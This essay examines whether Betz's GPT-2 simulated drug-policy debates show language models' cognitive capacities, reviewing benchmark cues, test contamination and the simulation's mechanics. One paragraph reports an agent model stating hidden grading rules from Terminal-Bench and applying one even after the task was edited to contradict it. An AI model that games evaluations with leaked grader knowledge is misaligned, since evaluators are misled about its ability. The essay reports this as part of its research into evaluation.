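# Simulated debates between language models as evidence of their cognitive capacities

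## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A simulated debate is an exchange on a contested question in which every participant's words come from a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Social scientists build such debates to study how opinions spread, and AI researchers use them to get better answers from models. The debates also raise the question of whether copies of a model show anything about its abilities when they hold a sensible conversation and change their views during it.

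Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, thought that simulated debates might provide evidence of language models' cognitive capacities. Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, described a debate on the legalisation of drugs among twenty participants, all run by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He gave five motives for the work, four of which have more to do with opinions than with AI. Researchers had long simulated debates with numbers in place of arguments, and Betz wanted to know whether their results would still hold when the participants argued in English. Using English would also let simulations include things that numbers represent badly, such as metaphor, slurs and the invention of new arguments. The modeller would not have to decide how reasons combine, such as whether they add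 up or a case is only as strong as its weakest link, because the language model would weigh the reasons. Simulations would also be easier to compare with records of real conversations.

The fifth motive was to explore the language models. Their test scores had risen sharply, but some of the gains came from superficial cues in the questions, and the models might have memorised many of the tasks. Betz wrote that, against this background, their ability to carry on a "self-sustaining, sensible conversation", in which the participants reasonably adjust their opinions, "may provide further evidence for the cognitive potential, if not capacities" of the models.

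With "may" and "further", Betz offers the conversation as tentative evidence that adds to other evidence. Of the two terms at the end of the sentence, a capacity is something a model can do now, under suitable conditions, and potential is what it could come to do with more training or with better software around it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise ties capabilities to performance "in specific conditions". "If not" can mean "and perhaps even" or "though not", and the first reading fits Betz better, because he goes on to assert a capacity. In the closing pages of the journal version (2022), in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, he writes that the simulation suggests GPT-2 has minimal argumentative capabilities and can "process and respond to reasons in a sensible way". Otherwise, he adds, its success would be "quite miraculous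 and unexplainable".

If the evidence supports the weaker claim, it seems to support the stronger one to some degree too, because a conversation can only point to a model's potential if the model did something in it that further training could build on. A claim about potential is also hard to refute, since a failed conversation in 2021 would not have ruled out that a larger GPT-2 could do better. The remark about miracles is easier to argue with. It is an inference to the best explanation: the conversation went well, the model's ability to handle reasons would explain this, and Betz sees no other explanation. Its strength depends on how good the rival explanations are.

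Betz did not design his experiments to rule out those rival explanations. He varied how the participants chose what to read, whether they wrote, and how adventurously, but he never replaced GPT-2 with another model or something cruder. His 2021 announcement of the paper lists only findings about opinions. There is also some tension among his motives. GPT-2 spares the modeller a theory of how reasons combine only if it already weighs arguments tolerably well, and the fifth motive was to explore whether it can weigh them at all.

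### Language models, prompts and agents

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates what a language model does with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives a probability for every word that might come next, for example 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". To write a text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the most probable next word is "the", at 0.77. This procedure is called sampling, and it produces every speech in a simulated debate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to quite different texts, so a single good conversation may be due to luck.

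A researcher can also use the same probabilities to measure how likely the network is to produce a sentence that somebody else has written. Betz uses this method to determine the opinions of his participants, who never state them directly. He compares how probable GPT-2 makes a sentence for legalisation and a sentence against it, given the posts that a participant currently holds.

The prompt is the text that the network has to continue. A model answers a question only to the extent that an answer is the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". A probable next word is "Charles", and then "Darwin". To get a new contribution to the debate, Betz uses a prompt that opens with an invitation to discuss the legalisation of drugs, continues with the posts that the participant holds, and ends with "I'd just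 add the following thought:". A plausible continuation is an opinion about drugs.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, while Betz's participants work with only eight posts of fewer than 70 words each. Text outside the window has no effect on the next word, and the network does not change during a conversation. A participant therefore "remembers" an argument only if software puts it back into the prompt.

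The network changes during training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts, such as instructions paired with good responses. Without it, models tend to continue the prompt in the same style instead of doing what it asks. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Betz used GPT-2 with no training beyond pretraining. Most models that people talk to today have been fine-tuned on instructions and then trained on human preferences, so they bring to a debate habits of compliance that GPT-2 was not trained to have.

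Researchers usually test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 questions in 57 fields, including medicine, mathematics and law, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A free conversation has no answer key for a model to memorise, which is part of its appeal as a test. But the lack of a key also causes most of the difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether the conversation was any good.

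In AI, "agent" now usually means a language model that can act in the world by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. Betz took the word from social simulation, where an agent is one simulated individual with rules of behaviour. In a simulated debate, an agent is one participant, consisting of a language model and the instructions, memory and rules that surround it. Everything in the agent apart from the model is called the scaffold. Commercial products have the same two layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system made of several models, a chat interface, web access and other components.

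Betz distinguishes his agents from the chatbots of the time by their "additional cognitive architecture", which is mainly the list of posts each agent holds and the rules by which it drops old posts and adopts new ones. All twenty agents use the same GPT-2 model and differ only in the text on their lists. Betz remarks that one could read the whole debate as a single agent thinking a topic through from changing perspectives.

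### The opinion models that Betz rebuilt

The lists and the rules come from an older line of research. An agent-based model of opinion is a computer program with a population of simulated individuals, a rule for who meets whom, and a rule for what a meeting does to their opinions. The researcher starts the program and watches whether the population agrees, scatters or splits. Betz rebuilt two models of this sort, in which the agents exchange reasons and the reasons are numbers. (His preprint refers to such models as "formal", the journal version as "symbolic".)

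Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, wanted to explain how a group can split into two opposed camps even if nobody tries to move away from people they dislike. Every argument in their model is worth +1 or −1, and an agent's opinion is the average of the few arguments it currently holds, so four pro arguments and two con arguments give an opinion of one third. At each step the program picks an agent, pairs it with a partner, usually one of similar opinion, and copies one of the partner's arguments to it. If the argument is new to the agent, the agent drops its least recent one. In one run, a hundred agents all began at exactly 0, each with five random pro arguments and five random con arguments. By chance, some drifted slightly towards the pro side and others towards the con side. They then met mostly agents who had drifted the same way, and who gave them more arguments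 for that side. After about 30,000 meetings, almost all the agents were at +1 or −1, in two camps of roughly equal size. In other runs, with twenty agents, a weak preference for similar partners always led to consensus.

In the other model, the reasons also differ in strength. In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) have each agent add up the weights of the reasons on each side and believe the side with the greater total. For example, an agent with three reasons of weight 2 and one of weight 0.5 for a claim, and one of weight 3.5 against it, believes the claim with strength 3. Fifty agents take turns sharing a reason with the whole group, but each can remember only seven. If they forget at random, or always forget the weakest reason, the group settles on one view. If they prefer to forget the weakest reason against the side that their reasons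 favour overall, the group usually splits in two, and only 45 of 1,000 runs reached a common view. Singer and colleagues argue that this way of forgetting is rational for anyone with a limited memory, so a group can polarise even when all its members are rational.

Betz kept these mechanisms as far as the technology allowed but replaced the numbers with English posts. This makes it an open question whether the agents respond to reasons. In Mäs and Flache's model, the program guarantees that they do, because a pro argument raises the agent's average. But the reasons in these numerical models are very thin. Singer and colleagues point out that their agents cannot challenge each other's reasoning or find a mistake in it. An English post can contain such a challenge or correction. But it has no preassigned value, and how far it moves an agent depends on GPT-2's probabilities. Those might track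 the content of the argument, or equally its tone, a repeated word, or the fact that it came last.

### Four claims in one

Betz's sentence about potential and capacities runs together several things that can come apart:

1. The conversation sustains itself, without a human adding to it along the way.
2. The conversation is sensible: the posts keep to the topic and a reader can follow them.
3. The agents change their opinions for reasons, that is, because of what an argument says and not because of its wording, its position in the text or the number of agents who hold it.
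4. The credit belongs to the language model, and not to the scaffold, the human-written posts that started the debate or a generous reader.

A conversation can sustain itself without being sensible, because the scaffold prompts the model again at every round and a language model always returns some next word. Continuing without repetition or drift could count as some evidence, but that criterion already includes a judgment about what is sensible.

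A conversation can seem sensible even if no one in it is responding to anyone else. If twenty people speak on the same topic in separate rooms, their speeches, read out in turn, may well pass for a discussion, since people who talk about drug policy, for example, tend to raise the same few issues. Researchers therefore often can't tell from the transcript alone whether the speakers heard each other. To find out, they have to change what an agent hears and see whether its opinion changes accordingly. If an agent's opinion shifts after a good argument but would have shifted just as far after a bad one, the shift is weak evidence of the agent's cognitive capacities.

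Simulated agents can change their opinions for reasons, in a thin sense, without any language model. The agents of Mäs and Flache do so when they acquire new arguments, but this is entirely the result of the averaging rule the two sociologists gave them. Betz acknowledges the scaffold around his language models by describing their ability as "mediated via ADAs" (artificial deliberative agents), but this leaves open how much the scaffold contributes. It determines which posts an agent sees, and in some conditions it selects them by how well they fit the agent's existing opinion.

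GPT-2 is long out of date as a test of what language models can do. By July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still. Betz's proposal remains interesting because it infers a model's capacity from the quality of a conversation the model produced. Better models do not by themselves make that inference more reliable. They write more fluently, which helps with the first two claims on the list, but a fluent post looks much the same whether or not the earlier argument influenced it.

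## Why are benchmark scores doubted as evidence of ability?

A correct answer on a benchmark, like a fluent post in a debate, doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In 2021, Betz raised the doubts that models might be relying on superficial cues, known as statistical cues, or on memorisation. He could cite an experiment for the cues, but memorisation was still a "suspicion". Researchers have since measured both, and the results vary considerably between models and between benchmarks.

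### Cues in the questions

The experiment that Betz cites concerns natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two large benchmarks for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, needed many items, so crowd workers were given a first sentence and asked to write three second sentences, one of each kind.

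Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that the workers who wrote the sentences had fallen into habits. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For a sentence that follows from it, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock. For a contradiction, the worker wrote that the woman is not taking money for her sticks, and for a sentence that neither follows nor contradicts, that she is selling them to help provide for her family. Vague numbers turned out to be typical of sentences that follow, "not" of contradictions, and purposes of the third kind. Some of the habits probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that follows. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the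 words most typical of that kind in SNLI.

To measure how well the habits predict the right answer, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on the second sentences alone. It registers only which words and pairs of words occur. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from another they have not seen, yet the program gave the right answer for 67% of SNLI, where always choosing the most common answer scores 34%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common answer.

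Gururangan and colleagues then split each test into the items this program got right and the items it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the items the program got right and 72.7% on the others. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues and that the field had overestimated the models. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing gives, on items where the simple cues had misled the program. The model must have used something else on those items, perhaps the meaning of the sentences or subtler cues.

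BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that learns by filling in missing words, seemed less dependent on the second sentence. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models on MultiNLI items with the first sentence deleted. BERT and two similar models dropped to about 35%, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer, while one older network still reached 45%. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that BERT did not answer from the second sentence alone. A model that always saw two sentences in training may fail on one because the input is unfamiliar, and still rely on cues when it has both.

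BERT did much worse on a test of argument comprehension, which is closer to what interested Betz. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) built the test around the assumptions that people leave out when they argue. For example, someone might argue that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. This assumes that most house cats face enemies. If most of them face none, the same reason can support the opposite claim. Each of the 1,970 items has a reason from a reader's comment on a *New York Times* debate, the claim it supports, and two possible assumptions, called warrants. The model has to pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim, while the other connects it to the opposite claim. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

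In a competition on this test, only one system scored above 60%. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for people with no training in the task. The median was 71%, and in five runs BERT failed to learn the task. Niven and Kao still thought the result was too good, because the items require knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied.

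They measured the value of a cue with two numbers. A word's coverage is the share of all items in which it occurs in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. Since there are two warrants to choose from, a word is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. For "not", the strongest single word, coverage was 0.64 and productivity 0.61. This may be because Habernal's crowd workers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed as little as possible to make it right, and the smallest change that reverses a sentence is often adding a "not".

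This cue alone helps less than it may seem. Choosing the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and guessing otherwise, would get 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, of the items right. On the test set, productivity was only 0.52, so the rule would barely beat guessing. BERT must have combined many cues. Niven and Kao found others, such as "is", "do" and "cannot", and noticed that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and look at different words.

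Niven and Kao then withheld parts of the argument. Given only the two warrants, without the claim or reason, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. The reasons added four points and the claims two, and Niven and Kao summed these figures to account for the whole 77%. The sum is rough, because the figures come from best runs and the gains need not add up. It shows only that cues are enough to reach such a score, and BERT could still have used something better when given the complete argument.

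Niven and Kao's mirrored test set is more convincing. In one of the original items, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Niven and Kao reversed the claim to "Google is a harmful monopoly" and left the reason and both warrants unchanged. The right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google, because people who chose another one would still end up at Google.

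An original item and its mirror image differ only in the claim and in which warrant is correct. A model that ignores the claim therefore picks the same warrant both times, gets one of the two items right, and scores exactly 50% over the whole set. This is true whether the model always picks the warrant with "not" or relies on subtler cues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored set, it averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%. The simpler models they tried did no better. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

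That verdict is fair for BERT after this particular training. But the 1,210 training items were full of cues, and nothing in them pushed BERT towards a harder method when an easy one worked. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether BERT could learn the capacity from different training. Mirroring can also leave some cues in place. Niven and Kao report that when they mirrored the training items too, BERT rose above chance again by exploiting patterns that linked words in the claim with words in the warrant. Their final set-up blocked these patterns as well.

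A model picks up cues of this kind from a benchmark's own training questions. Models that developers test without special preparation, such as GPT-2 as Betz used it, skip this training stage, but a model trained on a large part of the web may come across the questions anyway. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen three school maths questions of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The next question may still take the first model several steps of reasoning, while the second may be able to answer it by completing a familiar pattern.

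### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. The simplest case is a word-for-word copy. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around a hundred copies, their scores rose sharply towards the maximum.

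The team then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Both changes brought the scores down to nearly zero, the same level as models trained without any copies. The contaminated models had memorized the solutions and learned no mathematics that they could use elsewhere. These models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might learn something more general from the same copies.

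Rewording test items is a less effective way to expose memorised answers if the training data contain reworded versions too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such versions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train it on. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. One program picked out the training texts closest in content to each test item, and a language model then judged whether each text posed the same task or gave away the key idea. A check against 190 pairs the researchers had labelled by hand suggested that the model missed real equivalents more often than it reported false ones.

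They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the test items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for all the items in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Developers normally remove test items from training data using methods that mostly search for shared strings of text, and no single method detected more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains a documented function that does this. Any large collection of code will contain such a function, and human programmers learn from similar examples, so the figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. The finding still means that a high score on MBPP is poor evidence that a model can solve a problem unlike any in its training data.

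To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems written as short stories, for which they had found no equivalents in Olmo's data. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained the same three models again with 500 of those examples replaced by reworded MuSR problems, four for each of 125 test items. They estimated from MBPP that equivalents of a test item occur naturally at this rate of four in 10,000. The contaminated models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than the clean ones even on the other 125 test items, which had no equivalents in the training mix.

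The models improved on items that had no equivalents in the added data, which memorisation in the ordinary sense cannot explain. They seem to have learned how a MuSR problem usually goes. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" if the gain extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. In most of their experiments, the gain did not extend beyond the benchmark. After training on MuSR problems, for example, Olmo 3 did no better on a separate test with detective stories. It also gained little on MuSR from training on texts that were similar in content to the test items but not equivalent to them.

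The evidence that the gain is real is stronger than the evidence that it is shallow. Olmo 3 initially scored only 28% on the detective stories, where guessing gives 24%, so its flat score there is weak evidence that the gain is shallow. One of the other models improved on them slightly. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%. Part of Olmo's gain on MuSR comes from the clean model getting worse on the held-out items between the fifth and tenth rounds of training. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as "confounded" and warn against reading their results as proof that the gains are "illusory".

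Plain copying also persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check on four base models, meaning models without fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Base models normally go on to produce more questions in the same format. But ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced test material that was not in its input. After answering an algebra question from MMLU, it wrote out the next three questions of the test in order, with the options and the correct answers. It also reproduced a misprint from HumanEval, "examble".

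The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By this rule, ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek's model leaked 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

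| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when scores are adjusted for memorised items. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to under 4%, which can hardly be a fair estimate of its programming ability. But the adjustment also misses reworded versions of test items and items that a model memorised but did not recite, so the adjusted average could be too low or too high. The ranking is more informative than the average, because ERNIE's lead depended on items it could recite, while the Tencent and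 DeepSeek models' scores hardly depended on such items.

Models that work as agents show similar signs. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, asks for a harmonisation in the style of Bach but does not specify how high or low the voices may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, it included the exact ranges that the hidden grading program checks. During normal work on 63 tasks, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine, while its predecessor did so in one. According to an earlier audit that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, the model kept applying such a rule even after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it. A model that did this in a debate would be following its memory instead of responding to the arguments in front of it.

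### Scores that hold up

Two of the four base models scored almost as well when leaked items were excluded, so a high score does not have to come from recall. The same researchers also tested two agents on 89 familiar programming tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 76% of the familiar tasks and 63% of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% and 68%. The drop suggests that familiarity had inflated the original scores. Still, both models solved most of the altered tasks, for which a memorised solution would no longer have been right.

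A more drastic change lowered scores further. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in Python and in five languages that almost nobody uses, such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the best result in the rare languages was 11%, even though the models had the documentation and, in some runs, several attempts with feedback on their errors.

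The experiment shows that a model can score perfectly in one programming language and fail almost completely in another, so a Python benchmark does not establish how well a model programs in other languages. The failures do not prove that the models had merely recalled their Python solutions. The inventors of the other languages tested made them awkward on purpose, and a good human programmer with the manual for Whitespace, one of these languages, would also struggle. The models, among them GPT-5.4, date from the spring of 2026 or earlier and have since had stronger successors.

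### Problems with no known answer

Contamination is impossible when a problem has not yet been solved. In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. One of them concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that the determinant remains quick to compute for larger tables, while the work for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, at least with the best known methods. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

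On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP by an internal research version of its model Claude. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude also wrote the 70-page paper, with some help from Anthropic's researchers on the presentation, and a version of the proof in about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About four hours later, OpenAI published its own proof, also in a form that a computer can check. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at some of the key steps.

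Neither of the two doubts about benchmarks, guessing and memorisation, applies here. Most experts expected the conjecture to be true, so a model could have guessed that and earned full marks on a true-or-false benchmark. But it could not have guessed 73,000 lines of proof, because Lean rejects a proof with a single invalid step. There was no existing proof to memorise. A sceptic could still say that the model recombined techniques from papers in its training data. Human mathematicians do this too, to some extent, and Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, whose view 张 also reports, thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

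The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a less clean example. The result is beyond doubt, but it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the model. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof together with Claude. He announced it on 20 November 2026 and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

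These proofs show that some models of late 2026 can do difficult reasoning that they cannot have memorised. They do not validate the benchmark scores of other models, and certainly not those of GPT-2. They also give no success rate, because we cannot tell from a published proof how many other problems the same model failed to solve. Mathematics is also unusual in that a program such as Lean can check a proof, whereas no such check exists for a post on drug policy. And the ability to find a proof is not obviously the same as the ability to weigh somebody else's reasons on a question where reasonable people disagree.

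### What better evidence would have to avoid

A simulated debate has no answer key for a model to memorise, but it is still open to the kind of contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. People have argued online about legalising drugs for decades, so a model's training data will include most of the usual points, often in the order in which people make them. A model could continue a familiar debate in much the same way as ERNIE wrote out a test one question after another, and the result would be on topic, varied and sensible. Better evidence would need arguments that are unlikely to be in the training data, such as arguments about an invented case.

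The posts in Betz's simulation also contain cues, even though the debate has no right answers. An agent's opinion can depend on the words in a post, much as BERT's answers depended on the word "not".

Nwadike and colleagues argue that correct final answers are not enough to distinguish reasoning from memorisation or simple association, and that researchers should examine the steps in between. They also ask that the written steps be faithful, meaning that they are the steps that led the model to its answer. Debate seems well suited to examining these steps because it produces many of them in writing, and some researchers have used it as a check on memorised answers, but nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether the steps are faithful.

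Niven and Kao's mirrored items suggest a precise way to vary the arguments shown to an agent. A researcher could show one copy of the agent an argument and show an identical copy an argument for the opposite point, worded as similarly as possible. If both copies' opinions shift in the same direction, the content of the argument did not cause the shift.

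## How did Betz's simulated debate work, and what happened in it?

A debate in Betz's simulation lasts 150 steps. At each step, the program goes through the twenty agents one after another and does the following for each:

1. It determines the agent's peers, meaning the agents whose posts it may copy.
2. It drops one or two posts from the agent's list and adds the same number of new ones.
3. If the agent is of a type that writes, it has the agent write a post with a probability of 0.2.
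4. It measures the agent's opinion on a scale from 0 (against legalising drugs) to 1 (for it).

An agent's opinion depends only on its list of eight posts, which Betz calls its perspective. Two agents with the same eight posts in the same order have the same opinion, even if one of them has dropped a good argument that the other never had. Betz acknowledges that his agents break a well-known rule of rational belief, that one should take all of one's evidence into account. He describes the simulation as a model of bounded rationality, in which agents reason with limited means.

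### How posts spread

Each agent drops posts at random, with odds that depend on how long each post has been on its list. Agents that only listen drop one post per step, while agents that write drop two. In the pseudo-code in Betz's preprint, a post that the agent wrote at the previous step replaces a dropped one automatically, and the agent copies any other replacements from the lists its peers held at that step. New posts go to the end of the list, so GPT-2 reads them last.

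A post therefore stays in the debate only while at least one agent has it on its list. A new post reaches its author's list one step after the author writes it, and other agents can copy it from there one step later.

Betz compared four rules for choosing peers and posts. Under the random rule, the baseline, every agent is a peer of every other and copies posts at random. The bounded confidence rule uses an idea from an older opinion model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause. Under this rule, an agent also copies at random, but only from agents whose opinions differ from its own by less than 0.04. For example, an agent at 0.64 can copy only from agents between 0.60 and 0.68.

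The homophily rule is Betz's version of the preference for similar partners in Mäs and Flache's model. The agent picks one partner and copies random posts from that partner's list. The chance of picking a particular partner is proportional to (1 − *d*)^50, where *d* is the difference between the two opinions. A partner with the same opinion has a weight of 1, one 0.02 away has about 0.36, and one 0.1 away has about 0.005. Agents can copy from anyone, but they nearly always copy from someone who already agrees with them.

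The fourth rule, confirmation bias, replaces the biased forgetting in Singer and colleagues' model. The agent randomly draws as many posts as it needs and adopts them if they all confirm its opinion. Otherwise it draws the same number again and keeps the best-confirming posts from both draws. To find out how far a post confirms an opinion, the program adds the post to the list and measures the opinion again. Testing every post in circulation this way would have taken too much computing, so Betz used a small sample and called the rule "lazy".

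Betz's formula defines confirmation slightly oddly, by comparison with the agent's opinion at step 0. A post confirms the current opinion if it would leave the agent on the same side of that starting point, and it confirms more strongly the further from the starting point the agent would end up. Taken literally, an agent that began at 0.8 and now stands at 0.6 prefers a post that would take it to 0.5 over one that would take it back to 0.7.

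A post's content affects an agent's choice only under the confirmation bias rule. Under homophily and bounded confidence, the choice depends on the opinion of the agent that holds the post.

### How agents write

Betz gave each agent a 0.2 probability of writing at each step because trial runs in which every agent wrote at every step were "extremely noisy". With twenty agents, this produces about four new posts per step and 600 over a whole debate.

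The prompt for a new post opens with "Let's discuss legalization of drugs!" The sentence "I more or less agree with what my peers are saying here" comes after the agent's posts and before the closing line, "Regarding the legalization of drugs, I'd just add the following thought:". Each new post therefore continues a text in which the speaker has just more or less agreed with its peers.

The simulation has three types of agent. Listening agents only pass on the initial posts. The other two types write new posts and differ in how the program draws words from GPT-2's probabilities.

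| Type of agent | Posts replaced per step | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 1 | – | – |
| Narrow | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Creative | 2 | 1.4 | 0.95 |

Temperature changes the probabilities themselves. A temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, and higher temperatures make improbable words more likely and probable words less likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" is about three times as probable as "your" after "So long and thanks for" at a temperature of 1.0, but only about twice as probable at 1.4.

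Top-p excludes improbable words. The program ranks the words by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top and stops when the total reaches about the chosen value. In the example, a top-p of 0.5 leaves at most the two most probable words, "all" and "the", while a top-p of 0.95 also allows "your" and perhaps some rarer words. Betz compares the narrow setting to a conservative author who sticks to the obvious, and the creative setting to one who digresses easily and is hard to predict.

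With both settings, the program also used beam search, working on five candidate texts at a time, and applied a penalty that made GPT-2 less likely to repeat words.

### How the program measures an opinion

To measure an opinion, the program uses the same prompt up to the sentence about agreeing with one's peers and adds "And therefore, all in all,". It then calculates the probability GPT-2 assigns to prepared sentences as continuations, instead of having GPT-2 write one. Betz's examples are "All drugs should be legal." and "Decriminalize drugs!" for the pro side, and "No drugs should be legal." and "Drugs should be illegal." for the con side.

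The measure is perplexity, which is low if the model finds a text probable and high if it finds it unexpected. For a sentence of *l* words, let *p*₁ be the probability that the model gives to the first word after the prompt, *p*₂ the probability it gives to the second word after the prompt and the first word, and so on. The perplexity is then

PPL = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₗ)^(1/*l*)

For example, if a sentence has two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product of their inverses is 2 × 8 = 16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a language with just three words, all equally likely at every point, in which any text has a perplexity of 3. A perplexity of 4 thus means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

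The root makes sentences of different lengths comparable. Each additional word makes a sentence less probable, so without the root, "All drugs should be legal." would be at a disadvantage against "Decriminalize drugs!" because it is longer. The root should be the number of words in the sentence that the program is scoring. The preprint's formula instead uses the number of words in the prompt, an error that the journal version corrects. A prompt with eight posts can easily have 300 words, and the 300th root of 16 is about 1.01. With the preprint's formula, every sentence would have a perplexity close to 1 and every opinion would be close to 0.5. Betz reports opinions as high as 0.8, so his program can't have used that formula.

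The program averages the perplexities of the pro sentences, does the same for the con sentences, and calculates

opinion = PPL(con) / (PPL(pro) + PPL(con))

If the pro sentences have an average perplexity of 10 and the con sentences 15, the opinion is 15/25, or 0.6. GPT-2 predicts the con sentences less well, so the agent leans towards legalisation. An opinion of 0.8 requires the con sentences to have four times the perplexity of the pro sentences.

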